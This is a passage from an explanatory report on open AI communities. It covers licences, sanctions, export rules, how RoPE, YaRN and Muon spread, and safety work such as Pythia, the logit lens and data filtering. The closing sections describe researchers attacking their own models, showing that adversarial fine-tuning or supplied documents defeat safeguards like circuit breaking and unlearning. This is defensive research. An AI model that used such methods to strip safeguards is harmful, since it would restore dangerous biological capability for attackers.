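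Masakhane responded by making and publishing its own data. Aya also published its dataset, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use the data, including commercially. This avoids the paywall and gives a volunteer in Senegal the same rights as a company with a data centre, but only the company can do much with them. Cohere later built more Aya models on its own Command models and released the weights for non-commercial use only. The volunteers therefore need Cohere's permission to sell anything made with those models, even though companies can sell products made with the volunteers' examples.

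Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took the opposite approach. It builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that Mozilla describes as written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Under this Kaitiakitanga licence, which Te Hiku named after the Māori word for guardianship, the broadcaster holds the data as a guardian and others have to ask before using it. Te Hiku's leaders argue that companies should not be able to collect the language and sell it back to the people who speak it.

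A licence like this does not count as open source, because its purpose is to limit who may use the recordings. A community could still keep its recordings private and publish an open-source model, since the definition requires only a good description of the data. But it would then be unable to control what people did with the model.

Guardianship has practical problems too. A small broadcaster can't easily discover that a company has copied its recordings, let alone sue one on another continent. Somebody has to decide who speaks for the community, and friendly researchers with little time may not bother to ask. Still, control seems the better choice where a community can build its own tools and has good reason to distrust the likely buyers. Masakhane's members, by contrast, could not get data about their own languages, and a stricter licence might have made that worse.

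### Firewalls and refused licences

EleutherAI, LAION, Marin and SpeakLeash are nominally open to anyone, but all four rely on Discord. China blocks it, and Russia and Turkey both blocked it in October 2024. People can often get around a block, but a volunteer who has to do so every evening is less likely to stay.

A developer at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that publishes open models, told Linåker and colleagues that the team works on an internal server because of China's firewall. It uploads ordinary updates to GitHub and Hugging Face about once a week, and major ones every two or three months. Outsiders get the code and weights but not the discussion that led to them.

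The same developer could not get Meta's Llama, because Meta required people to apply for a licence and would not accept applications from mainland China. Meta made this decision itself, although it advertised the model as open. Copies of popular weights are easy to find, but using them without a licence is risky for anyone with an employer.

Location clauses affect richer countries as well. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under terms that withheld rights to the models from people living in the European Union and companies based there. The Chinese company Tencent excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models. Both companies probably wanted to avoid local rules on AI developers. As a result, some members of a volunteer project spread across Warsaw, Seoul and Nairobi may not legally be able to work on the same model as the others.

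### The Linux removals of 2024

The clearest precedent for excluding existing contributors comes from ordinary open-source software. Linux is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and thousands of people develop it in public, largely by email. On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its most senior developers, submitted a change that removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the list of maintainers. In the accompanying note, he cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation", but he did not specify the requirements or the documents.

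Other developers asked for an explanation, and some wanted the names restored. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over it, replied on 23 October that he would not reverse the change. He blamed much of the protest on Russian trolls and said nobody should expect him, as a Finn, to support Russian aggression.

James Bottomley, another long-standing maintainer, then gave the reason, based on legal advice. The US Treasury keeps a list of "specially designated nationals", people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. Nobody who worked for a listed company, or for one that a listed company owned or controlled, could be a Linux maintainer. Bottomley apologised for how the project had handled the removals. He said the project could not ignore US law because its infrastructure and many of its maintainers were in the United States, and he hoped it would not have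 to remove existing code as well.

The maintainers lost their authority over parts of the project, but their code stayed in Linux, and they could still download and modify it like anyone else. According to Bottomley, the removals depended on a person's employer, not their nationality. But the project removed people before explaining why and gave them no public way to contest the decision beforehand. Serge Semin, who had maintained several drivers, posted a long farewell to former colleagues.

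An AI community backed by an American non-profit could face the same demand, and it may know much less about its members. Someone who has contributed good code under a nickname for two years may work for a listed company, and the other members may never have thought to ask.

### NeurIPS and the wrong list

In AI, the most public dispute of this kind concerned NeurIPS, a conference where many open communities present their papers. NeurIPS is run by a foundation in San Diego, and its 2026 handbook, published on 23 March, linked to a US government database that includes dozens of Chinese organisations. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the link seemed to ban companies such as Huawei and SenseTime, along with their collaborators. China had supplied more papers than the United States the year before.

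Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that by 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology had accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". Chinese professional bodies withdrew funding for attendance and called for a boycott.

NeurIPS reversed course after four days. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and said it had linked to a tool that covers far more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion apology* reports that the new link leads to a narrower list of sanctioned people and companies.

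The corrected rule still excludes some researchers. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* treats peer review, editing and publishing as services, which US law forbids NeurIPS to provide to specially designated nationals. NeurIPS therefore rejects papers from anyone it reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with one. Bottomley cited the same list of specially designated nationals for Linux. The policy attributes the list to the State Department, but a Treasury office maintains it. Organisations that appear only on the government's other sanctions lists may submit.

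The Wire China found in April that, despite the apology, the association still refused to count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as achievements when assessing scientists. The rule that led to this penalty was unintended and had lasted four days. One Chinese researcher who had helped run earlier conferences said many colleagues would not submit, for fear of harming their careers.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint AI research between China and the United States had already peaked in 2019. A computer scientist at an American public university, whose research is all public, told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". This caution probably stops more work than the sanctions lists do, but it is much harder to measure because nobody records the messages that people decide not to send.

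### What export law exempts

Export controls, which restrict what crosses a border, constrain open communities less than sanctions do, which restrict dealings with particular people and organisations. The US Export Administration Regulations do not cover published technology or software, with narrow exceptions, chiefly for encryption software. Published means available to the public without limits on passing it on, and posting something on a website that anyone can read is enough. A separate exemption covers basic research that the researchers intend to publish.

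In January 2025 the US government applied the same principle to model weights. It proposed to control the export of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. It abandoned the rule in May, before most of it took effect.

Working in public therefore has a legal advantage. A training method is published as soon as a member posts it on an open Discord channel, while sending the same method privately to a colleague abroad may count as an export. In practice the difference is usually small, because most machine-learning know-how is not on the export control list. Sanctions still apply to work done in public. An engineer at a sanctioned company can read the whole channel, but a maintainer who reviews that engineer's code may be providing a prohibited service.

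China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, in a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The prohibited AI items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Few open communities are likely to work on either. Global Times is a state newspaper, and the experts it cites all say the changes won't impede exchange with other countries.

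AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the export controls Beijing is seeking would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The controls would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

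Under the American rule, publishing technology takes it out of the controls. The Chinese draft protects weights and papers that are already public, but the promise of simplified licensing suggests that a company might need a licence before it first releases something on the list. If so, officials could delay a release or attach conditions to it, and a Chinese volunteer who wanted to share restricted work in progress with a foreign project would have to find out whether that counts as an export. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, so this may affect very few releases.

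The public consultation closed on 15 November. Although the rules are not final, exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. Communities outside China now do much of their work on Chinese weights. If access were limited, they could keep the weights they have already downloaded but would have no say in whether new ones are released.

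## How do these communities come up with new ideas?

Licences, firewalls and sanctions restrict people and software, but an idea posted publicly can reach the other side of the world the same day. Three techniques that companies now use in large language models spread this way. One began on a Chinese-language blog, one in posts on Reddit, and one in a public contest to train a small model quickly.

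### What working in public adds

Phang and colleagues think the joking tone of EleutherAI's Discord server helps its research, because it makes members more comfortable admitting that an experiment failed. Reading about a failure can save another group weeks of trying the same approach. The discussion also attracts researchers from elsewhere who are stuck on similar problems.

Since nobody has to approve a project at EleutherAI, members can test an idea soon after someone mentions it. Phang and colleagues say this makes the conversation more serious, because people know that others may act on what they write.

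Some ideas come from people who trained in another field. Su Jianlin, who invented the technique from the Chinese blog, studied pure mathematics. On a personal web page, Su describes neglecting mathematics for neural networks and jokes about not having a string of papers at the main AI conferences.

Shared code lets people contribute without joining a discussion. EleutherAI's members published VQGAN-CLIP, a program that makes pictures from a written description, as a notebook that anyone could run in a web browser. People copied it, changed a setting or a step, and posted the results. Phang and colleagues report that many of these variants improved on the original.

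A public contest sets a fixed task and a way to score it. Contestants start from the current record holder's code, change something, and find out whether it helped. They don't need to persuade anyone that the idea is interesting, so contests suit useful but dull improvements.

### Rotary position embeddings

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compare tokens with each other through an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It then multiplies one token's query by another's key, and the result (the dot product) determines how much the first token draws on the second. This calculation alone ignores word order, so the model needs some way to mark position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

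GPT-3 added a learned list of numbers for each position. This is simple, but it doesn't encode the fact that positions 5 and 8 are as far apart as positions 105 and 108. Google's T5 model adjusted the score of each pair of tokens based on the distance between them. This requires a full table of pairs, which rules out some forms of attention that need less computation.

Su (2021), in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, found a way to mark each token's position so that only the distances between tokens affect the result. The post, dated 23 March 2021, groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow in proportion to the token's position. If the rotation is 10 degrees per position, an arrow at position 5 turns by 50 degrees and one at position 8 by 80. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between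 them, so the positions matter only through the 30-degree difference in rotation, which is the same for positions 105 and 108. In symbols, a query q at position m becomes q·e^(imθ), a key k at position n becomes k·e^(inθ), and their dot product depends on the positions only through (m − n)θ. Each pair of numbers has its own θ, so some arrows turn quickly and others very slowly.

Su had little evidence at first that this made models better. On a Chinese test of matching legal cases, the new model scored 69.79 per cent when it could read 1,024 tokens, against 68.29 per cent with 512. Su knew of no other Chinese tasks suitable for testing long texts and asked readers to suggest some.

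Many of EleutherAI's members first asked how this differed from an older method that also used waves and angles. Then they tested it. EleutherAI published the results on 20 April 2021, four weeks after Su's post. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* compares the loss of models that were alike except in how they marked position:

| Method | About 125 million parameters, web text | About 1.4 billion parameters, the Pile |
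|---|---|---|
| Learned positions, as in GPT-3 | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Distances, as in T5 | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

Although the differences look small, the larger rotary model learned about 30 per cent faster than the one with GPT-3's method and 10 to 20 per cent faster than the one with T5's. The rotations added only 1 to 3 per cent to the running time. EleutherAI also published code that others could paste into their own models and asked readers to cite Su's paper.

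EleutherAI used rotary position embedding (RoPE) in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and Google and Meta used it in PaLM and LLaMA. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Xu, Men and colleagues) calls it the "de facto choice" in many language models.

EleutherAI deserves only part of the credit for this, because Su released an English paper that same spring, and Google or Meta might have picked up the idea from there. EleutherAI added a test in English, on a fairly large model, by people who had not invented the method. This was valuable because many proposed improvements to transformers fail when someone else tries them. EleutherAI complained in its post that very few work well across different code and tasks.

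### From Reddit posts to YaRN

Even with rotary embeddings, Meta's first LLaMA models did badly on inputs much longer than the 2,048-token sequences they were trained on, which are a few pages of text. Pretraining them again on longer sequences would have cost far more than most of their users could afford.

The trouble comes from how fast the pairs of numbers rotate. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest takes tens of thousands. Over 2,048 tokens, the slow pairs turn through only a small part of a circle, so a longer text moves them to angles that never came up in training.

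In 2023 a developer known as kaiokendev and a team led by Shouyuan Chen found the same partial fix at about the same time. To fit a text s times longer than those the model was trained on, they divided every position by s and then fine-tuned the model briefly. This kept the rotation angles that encode position within the range the model had seen in training, but it also slowed the fastest rotations, which distinguish neighbouring tokens. Beyond about eight times the original length, the output deteriorated even after fine-tuning.

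A user called bloc97 posted a better way to make language models handle longer text on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run these models on their own machines. Many models encode each token's position as a set of rotations at different speeds. To extend the text length by a factor s, bloc97's rule slows the slowest rotation by s, leaves the fastest unchanged, and slows the rest by amounts in between. This worked on existing models without fine-tuning. In a second post, another user, emozilla, suggested increasing the factor as the text grows, so that the change would not worsen results on short inputs.

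After fine-tuning, however, bloc97's rule did worse than simple division, because it moved some hands slightly beyond the angles the model had seen in its original training. In a later account, EleutherAI traces the fix to a GitHub pull request. For LLaMA models, the fix keeps the speed of hands that turn more than 32 times over the original length. It slows those that complete less than one turn by the full factor, and those in between by an intermediate amount.

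*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) described the whole series that September. Its contact details identify Bowen Peng as bloc97 and Jeffrey Quesnelle as emozilla, both of Nous Research. Another co-author was a member of EleutherAI. The team added one more step, multiplying every query and key by 0.1 × ln(s) + 1, which makes attention a little more concentrated as s grows. They found this formula by trial on four sizes of LLaMA.

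YaRN extended Llama 2's context window from about 4,000 tokens to about 128,000 with 600 steps of fine-tuning. For the version with 7 billion parameters, that took 384 processor-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which a small group can rent. Peng and colleagues report that the method needs 10 times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods. In a test on only ten documents, prediction error kept falling as the model read further into a document. The version with 13 billion parameters fell from 55.8 to 51.9 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, although the paper says YaRN has "no downsides".

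Before the paper came out, Meta's Code Llama used the scaling from bloc97's post, and Alibaba's Qwen 7B used emozilla's variant. On the Chinese blog, Su responded to bloc97's rule with another method, which handled long texts better without fine-tuning but ran much more slowly. *Jet-Long*, a 2026 paper, describes lengthening a model's input without retraining as the dominant way to deploy open-weight models on long texts.

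The underlying method may change. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* argues that rotary embeddings help a model during training but later become the main obstacle to longer inputs, and proposes removing them once training ends.

### Muon and the speedrun

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that Keller Jordan runs on GitHub. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on new text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the fastest time wins. The baseline program, from May 2024, took 45 minutes.

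After each batch of text, the usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately. Most of a model's weights are arranged in large grids, or matrices, and another optimiser, Muon, treats each matrix as a whole. For each one, it keeps a running total of the changes computed from recent batches. This total is also a matrix, in which a few patterns usually dominate and many others are weak. Muon evens them out, so that a weak pattern changes the weights as much as a strong one.

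Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon sets all the strengths to one, which leaves UVᵀ, and moves the weights by that matrix times a step size. Calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a 2026 article on speeding up this step, notes that the rest of Muon closely resembles ordinary training with momentum.

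*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained with the optimiser learn over 30 per cent more from the same amount of text, with less than 3 per cent extra running time. The optimiser also made the speedrun record 1.35 times faster. Jordan trusts the record more than published comparisons. A contestant, varunneal, quotes Jordan as seeing no relationship between good-looking results in a paper and whether an optimiser works. Researchers who propose a new optimiser normally also set up the old one for comparison and have little reason to spend weeks tuning it, whereas rivals in a contest have good reason to get the most out of the old method.

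Muon's success on a tiny model might not have carried over to a big one. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, tried Muon on larger models in 2025. Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?* describes the result as equivalent to roughly doubling the available computing power. Moonshot later used Muon for Kimi K2, and Z.AI used it for GLM-4.5. Su Jianlin was at Moonshot by then, and the Muon page by Jordan and colleagues later linked to Su's explanation of why the team chose it.

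Marin's community ran a stricter comparison. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that Muon and similar optimisers were 30 to 40 per cent faster per step than a carefully tuned AdamW. This is less than many papers had claimed, but close to what Jordan and colleagues reported from the contest. Moonshot's higher figure may partly reflect how carefully each team tuned AdamW. The comparison also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse with longer training, so results from a contest whose runs now last less than two minutes may not hold for longer ones.

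Very few speedrun records contain anything as new as Muon. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which cut the time to 1.43 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that contributed to the drop, the largest of which saved about four seconds. The changes include better ways to line up documents, fetch data and multiply matrices. Contestants also borrow freely from existing techniques, such as rotary embeddings, which Jordan lists in *modded-nanogpt* as part of the winning code.

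### Does openness produce more ideas?

These three cases are all successes, picked because big companies ended up using the results. They show that openness can work, but not how often it does. To find out whether open groups have more good ideas than closed ones, someone would have to count the ideas that each kind of group tried and dropped. EleutherAI's old messages might allow a rough count for open groups, but companies do not publish their internal messages.

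The origins of the three ideas are also weaker evidence than they might seem that openness produces new ideas. Su worked out rotary embeddings before EleutherAI was involved. Two groups thought of dividing positions at about the same time, so the idea would have appeared without the Reddit community. Openness had a clearer effect on how the ideas were tested and improved. Strangers tested rotary embeddings within four weeks, and people publicly used, criticised and fixed bloc97's rule before there was a paper. My guess is that closed laboratories have about as many ideas per researcher, but open groups find out sooner which of their ideas are wrong.

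Much open work seems to go unused. The Hugging Face Hub hosted almost two million models when Linåker and colleagues wrote, but a study they cite found that 1 per cent of models accounted for 99 per cent of downloads. Other research they cite describes users as "nomadic", because they gather around a new model when it comes out and soon leave for a newer one. While there, they mostly ask for documentation, help or wider access, and seldom improve the model itself.

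This suggests that more published models do not necessarily mean more people building on each other's work. However, 1 per cent of two million is about 20,000 models, and downloads are a poor measure of how ideas spread. Someone who puts rotary embeddings into a new model doesn't need to download Su's. How quickly people move on may be the more serious problem, because improvements add up only if people stay with the same thing for a while. Speedrun contestants do this, since each starts from the last record.

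### Ideas without credit

EleutherAI accepts that others may use its ideas without credit. Phang and colleagues say that EleutherAI documents some findings on its blog when nobody writes them up formally, but that this is not always enough. They cite a social media post about rotary embeddings as an example of correcting the record.

Pseudonyms make it harder to give credit. *LongRoPE2* (2025), a conference paper on long inputs, attributes bloc97's rule to the forum "LocalLLaMA" rather than to bloc97. According to Peng and colleagues, Code Llama's developers used a different name for the same scaling. The developers may have borrowed the idea or reached it independently, and the name alone does not show which. Peng got a widely used paper out of the work, but a person who posts one good comment and never writes it up usually gets no credit.

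Some people take more care to credit others. NovelAI's *Why random rotations are good for RoPE*, a post about a newer variant of RoPE, gives most of the credit to another blogger and compares that person to Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray images helped others find the structure of DNA. It also invites readers to discuss the idea on EleutherAI's Discord server. But giving credit is a courtesy, and a company that reads the same server has no obligation to disclose that it does.

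### AI agents enter the contest

In 2025 AI agents were poor at this kind of research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether they could reproduce 19 past improvements from the speedrun, given the previous record's code, and they struggled even when they also had hints.

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found four official records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited to an agent alongside a person. Specialist teams had built all four agents for this sort of work, and METR judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. In June, Wang (2026) announced that AI-driven work at Recursive had cut the main record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

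A related contest shows more clearly what agents can do alone. Contestants may change only the optimiser, and whoever reaches the target in the fewest training steps wins. This rewards better methods more than faster code, as *the era of (auto) research* explains (Bakouch, 2026). In May 2026, Prime Intellect reported that its agents had reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, after about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but had trouble coming up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Opus kept stopping, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours on the same few settings.

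The human record then fell to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 later runs by 18 models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days. The agents had improved by about 200 steps but were behind again, because people, some presumably with help from AI, had improved the record by 390. Fable 5 had still closed 82 per cent of the gap between the starting point and the human record, so human leads of this kind may not last.

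The most immediate change for volunteers is that an agent can now do the tuning and combining all night, work that used to be a good way for a newcomer to make a small but real contribution. An agent also helps people with a new idea by testing it while they sleep. But 10,000 training runs cost a good deal, so this helps most where a sponsor pays for the chips. Communities may not have to pay for a closed model as well, since the open-weight Kimi K3 came third in Prime Intellect's comparison, though few volunteers have the hardware to run it. Maintainers also have more machine-written proposals to check.

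Agents could also make failed experiments much easier to find. Prime Intellect published the agents' notes, scripts and logs from all of those roughly 10,000 runs, including the failed ones. No volunteer would write up that many failures, and reading them all would probably take an agent too.

Bakouch also suggests using speedruns to train AI models to do research, rewarding them whenever they beat the last record. Volunteers' public records would then be the targets for systems that compete with those volunteers. A developer could do this without asking the volunteers, who would have no obvious claim to credit or payment.

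## What have open communities contributed to AI safety research?

Rotary embeddings and Muon made language models better or cheaper to train, but what AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, most need from open communities is models whose internals they can examine. Someone who uses a model through a company's website sees only its output. The company can also replace the model at any time, and then nobody can repeat experiments done on the old one.

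Open weights let researchers examine and change the calculations inside a model. To find out where a behaviour came from, they also need the training text and copies of the model from different points in training. They need an agreed way to measure results, too. Few companies supply all of this, so open communities have built much of it.

### Pythia's saved checkpoints

Pythia is EleutherAI's family of models for studying training. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. They are close together at the start, when a model changes quickly, and 1,000 steps apart later. Anyone can look up the text a model was trained on between two checkpoints.

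A researcher can test how a particular text affects a model by loading an earlier checkpoint, changing the training text that comes next and rerunning the rest of the training. If nothing else differs, any change in the result comes from the new text.

To test whether changing the training text could reduce gender stereotypes, Pythia's developers went back to a point with about 7 per cent of training left, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished the run. The new models gave fewer stereotyped answers on a test about which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Changing a fairly small amount of text near the end of training could therefore weaken a bias the model had been learning from the start.

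Researchers still use Pythia to study how the timing of training affects a model. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained the 160-million-parameter version on two harmless tasks, one of which was sorting news articles by subject. They kept the amount of training on each task the same but varied when it happened. The later the model had trained on a task, the faster it tended to relearn it. This matters for efforts to make models forget something permanently.

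Pythia is old by the field's standards, though. Its largest model is far smaller than Kimi K3, and each model was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so a pattern that holds across all eight sizes may not hold for the models that now raise safety concerns.

### A common way to mark the exam

One research group may score a model on a multiple-choice exam by comparing how likely it is to write each letter, A to D, while another compares how likely it is to write the full text of each answer. EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness settles such details in advance with a file for each test, which sets the wording of the questions and how the software marks an answer. Researchers can report the file's version number with their scores.

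The best-known lesson from the Harness, that a model's score can depend on how a test is implemented, came from a dispute about the Harness's own results. In June 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which relied on the Harness, noticed that Meta's largest LLaMA model scored much lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than Meta had reported. Hugging Face compared three programs that ran the test. The model scored about 64 per cent with two of them and 49 per cent with the Harness. The questions were the same, but the Harness compared the full text of the answers, while the other programs used only the answer letters.

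That 15-point gap appeared with no change to the model, and it is larger than many of the improvements that developers announce. All three programs were public, so outsiders could find the cause, and the leaderboard switched to a corrected version. A shared tool can still measure the wrong thing, but it does so in the same way for everyone, and people can see how.

Safety researchers depend on ordinary exam scores to test safeguards. They usually have to show that a safeguard removes a dangerous ability and leaves useful ones intact, and they check the useful ones by comparing the model's scores before and after adding the safeguard.

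### From a forum post to a standard method

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. One of its standard methods, the logit lens, first appeared in August 2020, when a blogger who goes by nostalgebraist described it in a post on LessWrong, a forum whose members write a great deal about AI risk.

A model such as GPT-2 processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. The model converts this list into scores, called logits, for every token that could come next only after the last layer. nostalgebraist's logit lens applies the same conversion to the lists from earlier layers. The model computes W·norm(h_L), where h_L is the list after the last layer, "norm" rescales the numbers, and W is the matrix that produces the scores. The logit lens computes W·norm(h_ℓ) for any earlier layer ℓ.

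In GPT-2, the early scores often made sense, though they could have been just noise. A reasonable guess at the next word appeared about halfway through the layers, and later layers improved it.

The logit lens takes a few lines of code and no training, so other people soon tried it on their own models. It worked badly on some, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, probably because their middle layers represent information differently from the last one. In 2023 Nora Belrose of EleutherAI and colleagues published the tuned lens, which applies a small learned adjustment, A_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ, to each layer's output before converting it into predictions. This made the results more reliable across models, but the learned adjustment might find patterns that the model doesn't use.

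Safety researchers now use the original lens to check whether unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, has left any of that knowledge behind. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) examined two versions of an unlearning method. With one version, the lens could recover some of the knowledge from the middle layers even though the model no longer answered correctly. With the other, the lens could not recover it from any layer, but a little fine-tuning on relevant examples brought it back.

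The logit lens is a simple idea, so somebody else would probably have thought of it before long. It also depended on OpenAI, because nostalgebraist could only try it after the company released GPT-2's weights. The forum contributed by letting someone publish a half-explained observation straight away, without an institution or a finished paper.

Most people who study the internals of AI models use existing code. Neel Nanda built TransformerLens in 2022 after leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other contributors later took over its maintenance. The library loads dozens of open models in a common format and lets a researcher record or overwrite the numbers at almost any point inside them. Joseph Bloom, one of those contributors, started SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders. These are small networks trained to separate a model's internal numbers into features, each ideally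 corresponding to one recognisable thing, such as a language or a tone of voice.

Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started, lets people browse such features without writing code. When Anthropic released software in 2025 for tracing how a model reaches an answer, Neuronpedia provided the public interface. All three projects began outside the big companies, and grants later paid for some of the work. They also all began with one or two people, a weakness they shared with Marin during the summer when it had a single engineer for training.

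### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The largest safety experiment from an open community concerns keeping a model from ever learning dangerous knowledge. Refusal training and unlearning often leave that knowledge in the weights, and people who download the weights can recover it with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering dangerous facts out of a model's pretraining data makes it much harder for an attacker to get harmful help from the model. The team came from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. CoreWeave donated the processors used to develop the filters.

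The research concerned biology that could help someone create a biological threat. To avoid testing a model on real instructions, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public exam of about 1,200 questions. The answers are harmless, but a person who understood the dangerous material would probably know them. However, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

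The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for about 6,000 terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents classifies the rest to select which ones to remove. The whole filter took a day and a half to run on 80 processors and used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

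The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as the Pythia model of that size. Each read 550 billion tokens, of which the first 500 billion were general web text and the last 50 billion included more instructions and specialist material. O'Brien and colleagues compared three main versions:

| Version | First 500 billion tokens | Last 50 billion tokens |
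|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Everything stays | Everything stays |
| Weak filter | Word list alone, which removes 8.42 per cent of documents | Both stages, which remove 4.96 per cent |
| Strong filter | Word list alone, which removes 8.42 per cent of documents | Word list alone, which removes 9.36 per cent |

The careful second stage therefore affected only the last eleventh of the training text, and only in one version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the filtering method threw out many harmless documents. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes the filter as removing "only the relevant materials", which is more precise than a list of words can be.

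The filtered models scored close to chance on the dangerous subject when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. On general tests, which the team ran with the Evaluation Harness, they did about as well as the unfiltered model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, reports a slight drop on MMLU with the strong filter and concludes that developers are more likely to remove too little data than too much.

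### What happened when the team attacked its own models

In the main test, the team fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, to see whether filtering had a lasting effect. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. By the team's count, this amount of hostile fine-tuning was more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

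For comparison, the team also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing is disrupted when a forbidden subject comes up. This safeguard failed after a small amount of hostile fine-tuning. It also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, although the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles. A hospital or school that adapted a circuit-broken model for its own use could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

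However, filtering offers little protection when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a short scientific summary containing the answer to each. The filtered models then did almost as well as the unfiltered one, because they could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking did better because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up. The two safeguards together protected against more attacks than either did alone, but every defence the team tested failed when they combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

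O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that can read documents adds little for an attacker who already has them, since the attacker can read them too. That was a fair point about models that answered one question at a time, but it is weaker for a model that can work through hundreds of papers, plan a long task and detect its own mistakes.

The paper also reports an experiment that failed. The team suspected that teaching a model false biology would be a better safeguard than leaving the dangerous material out, so they had an AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and added them to the training text. This often raised the model's scores on the dangerous subject, possibly because the false papers taught it enough about how such questions are worded to help it guess. Other groups can now avoid spending their computing budgets on the same idea.

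Filtering also doesn't seem to work for everything. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A technical fact appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily infer it. But a model doesn't need any particular facts to be rude or to go along with a bad request.

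### How the idea has held up

In the same month, August 2025, Anthropic published a similar study. Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered, and also found that filtering could reduce dangerous knowledge. So the basic result would have come out without EleutherAI. But EleutherAI and its partners published the models, the code and a detailed description of the filtering method, which let other people look for faults. EleutherAI argues that companies have little reason to do this, because details of pretraining help competitors and can attract copyright lawsuits.

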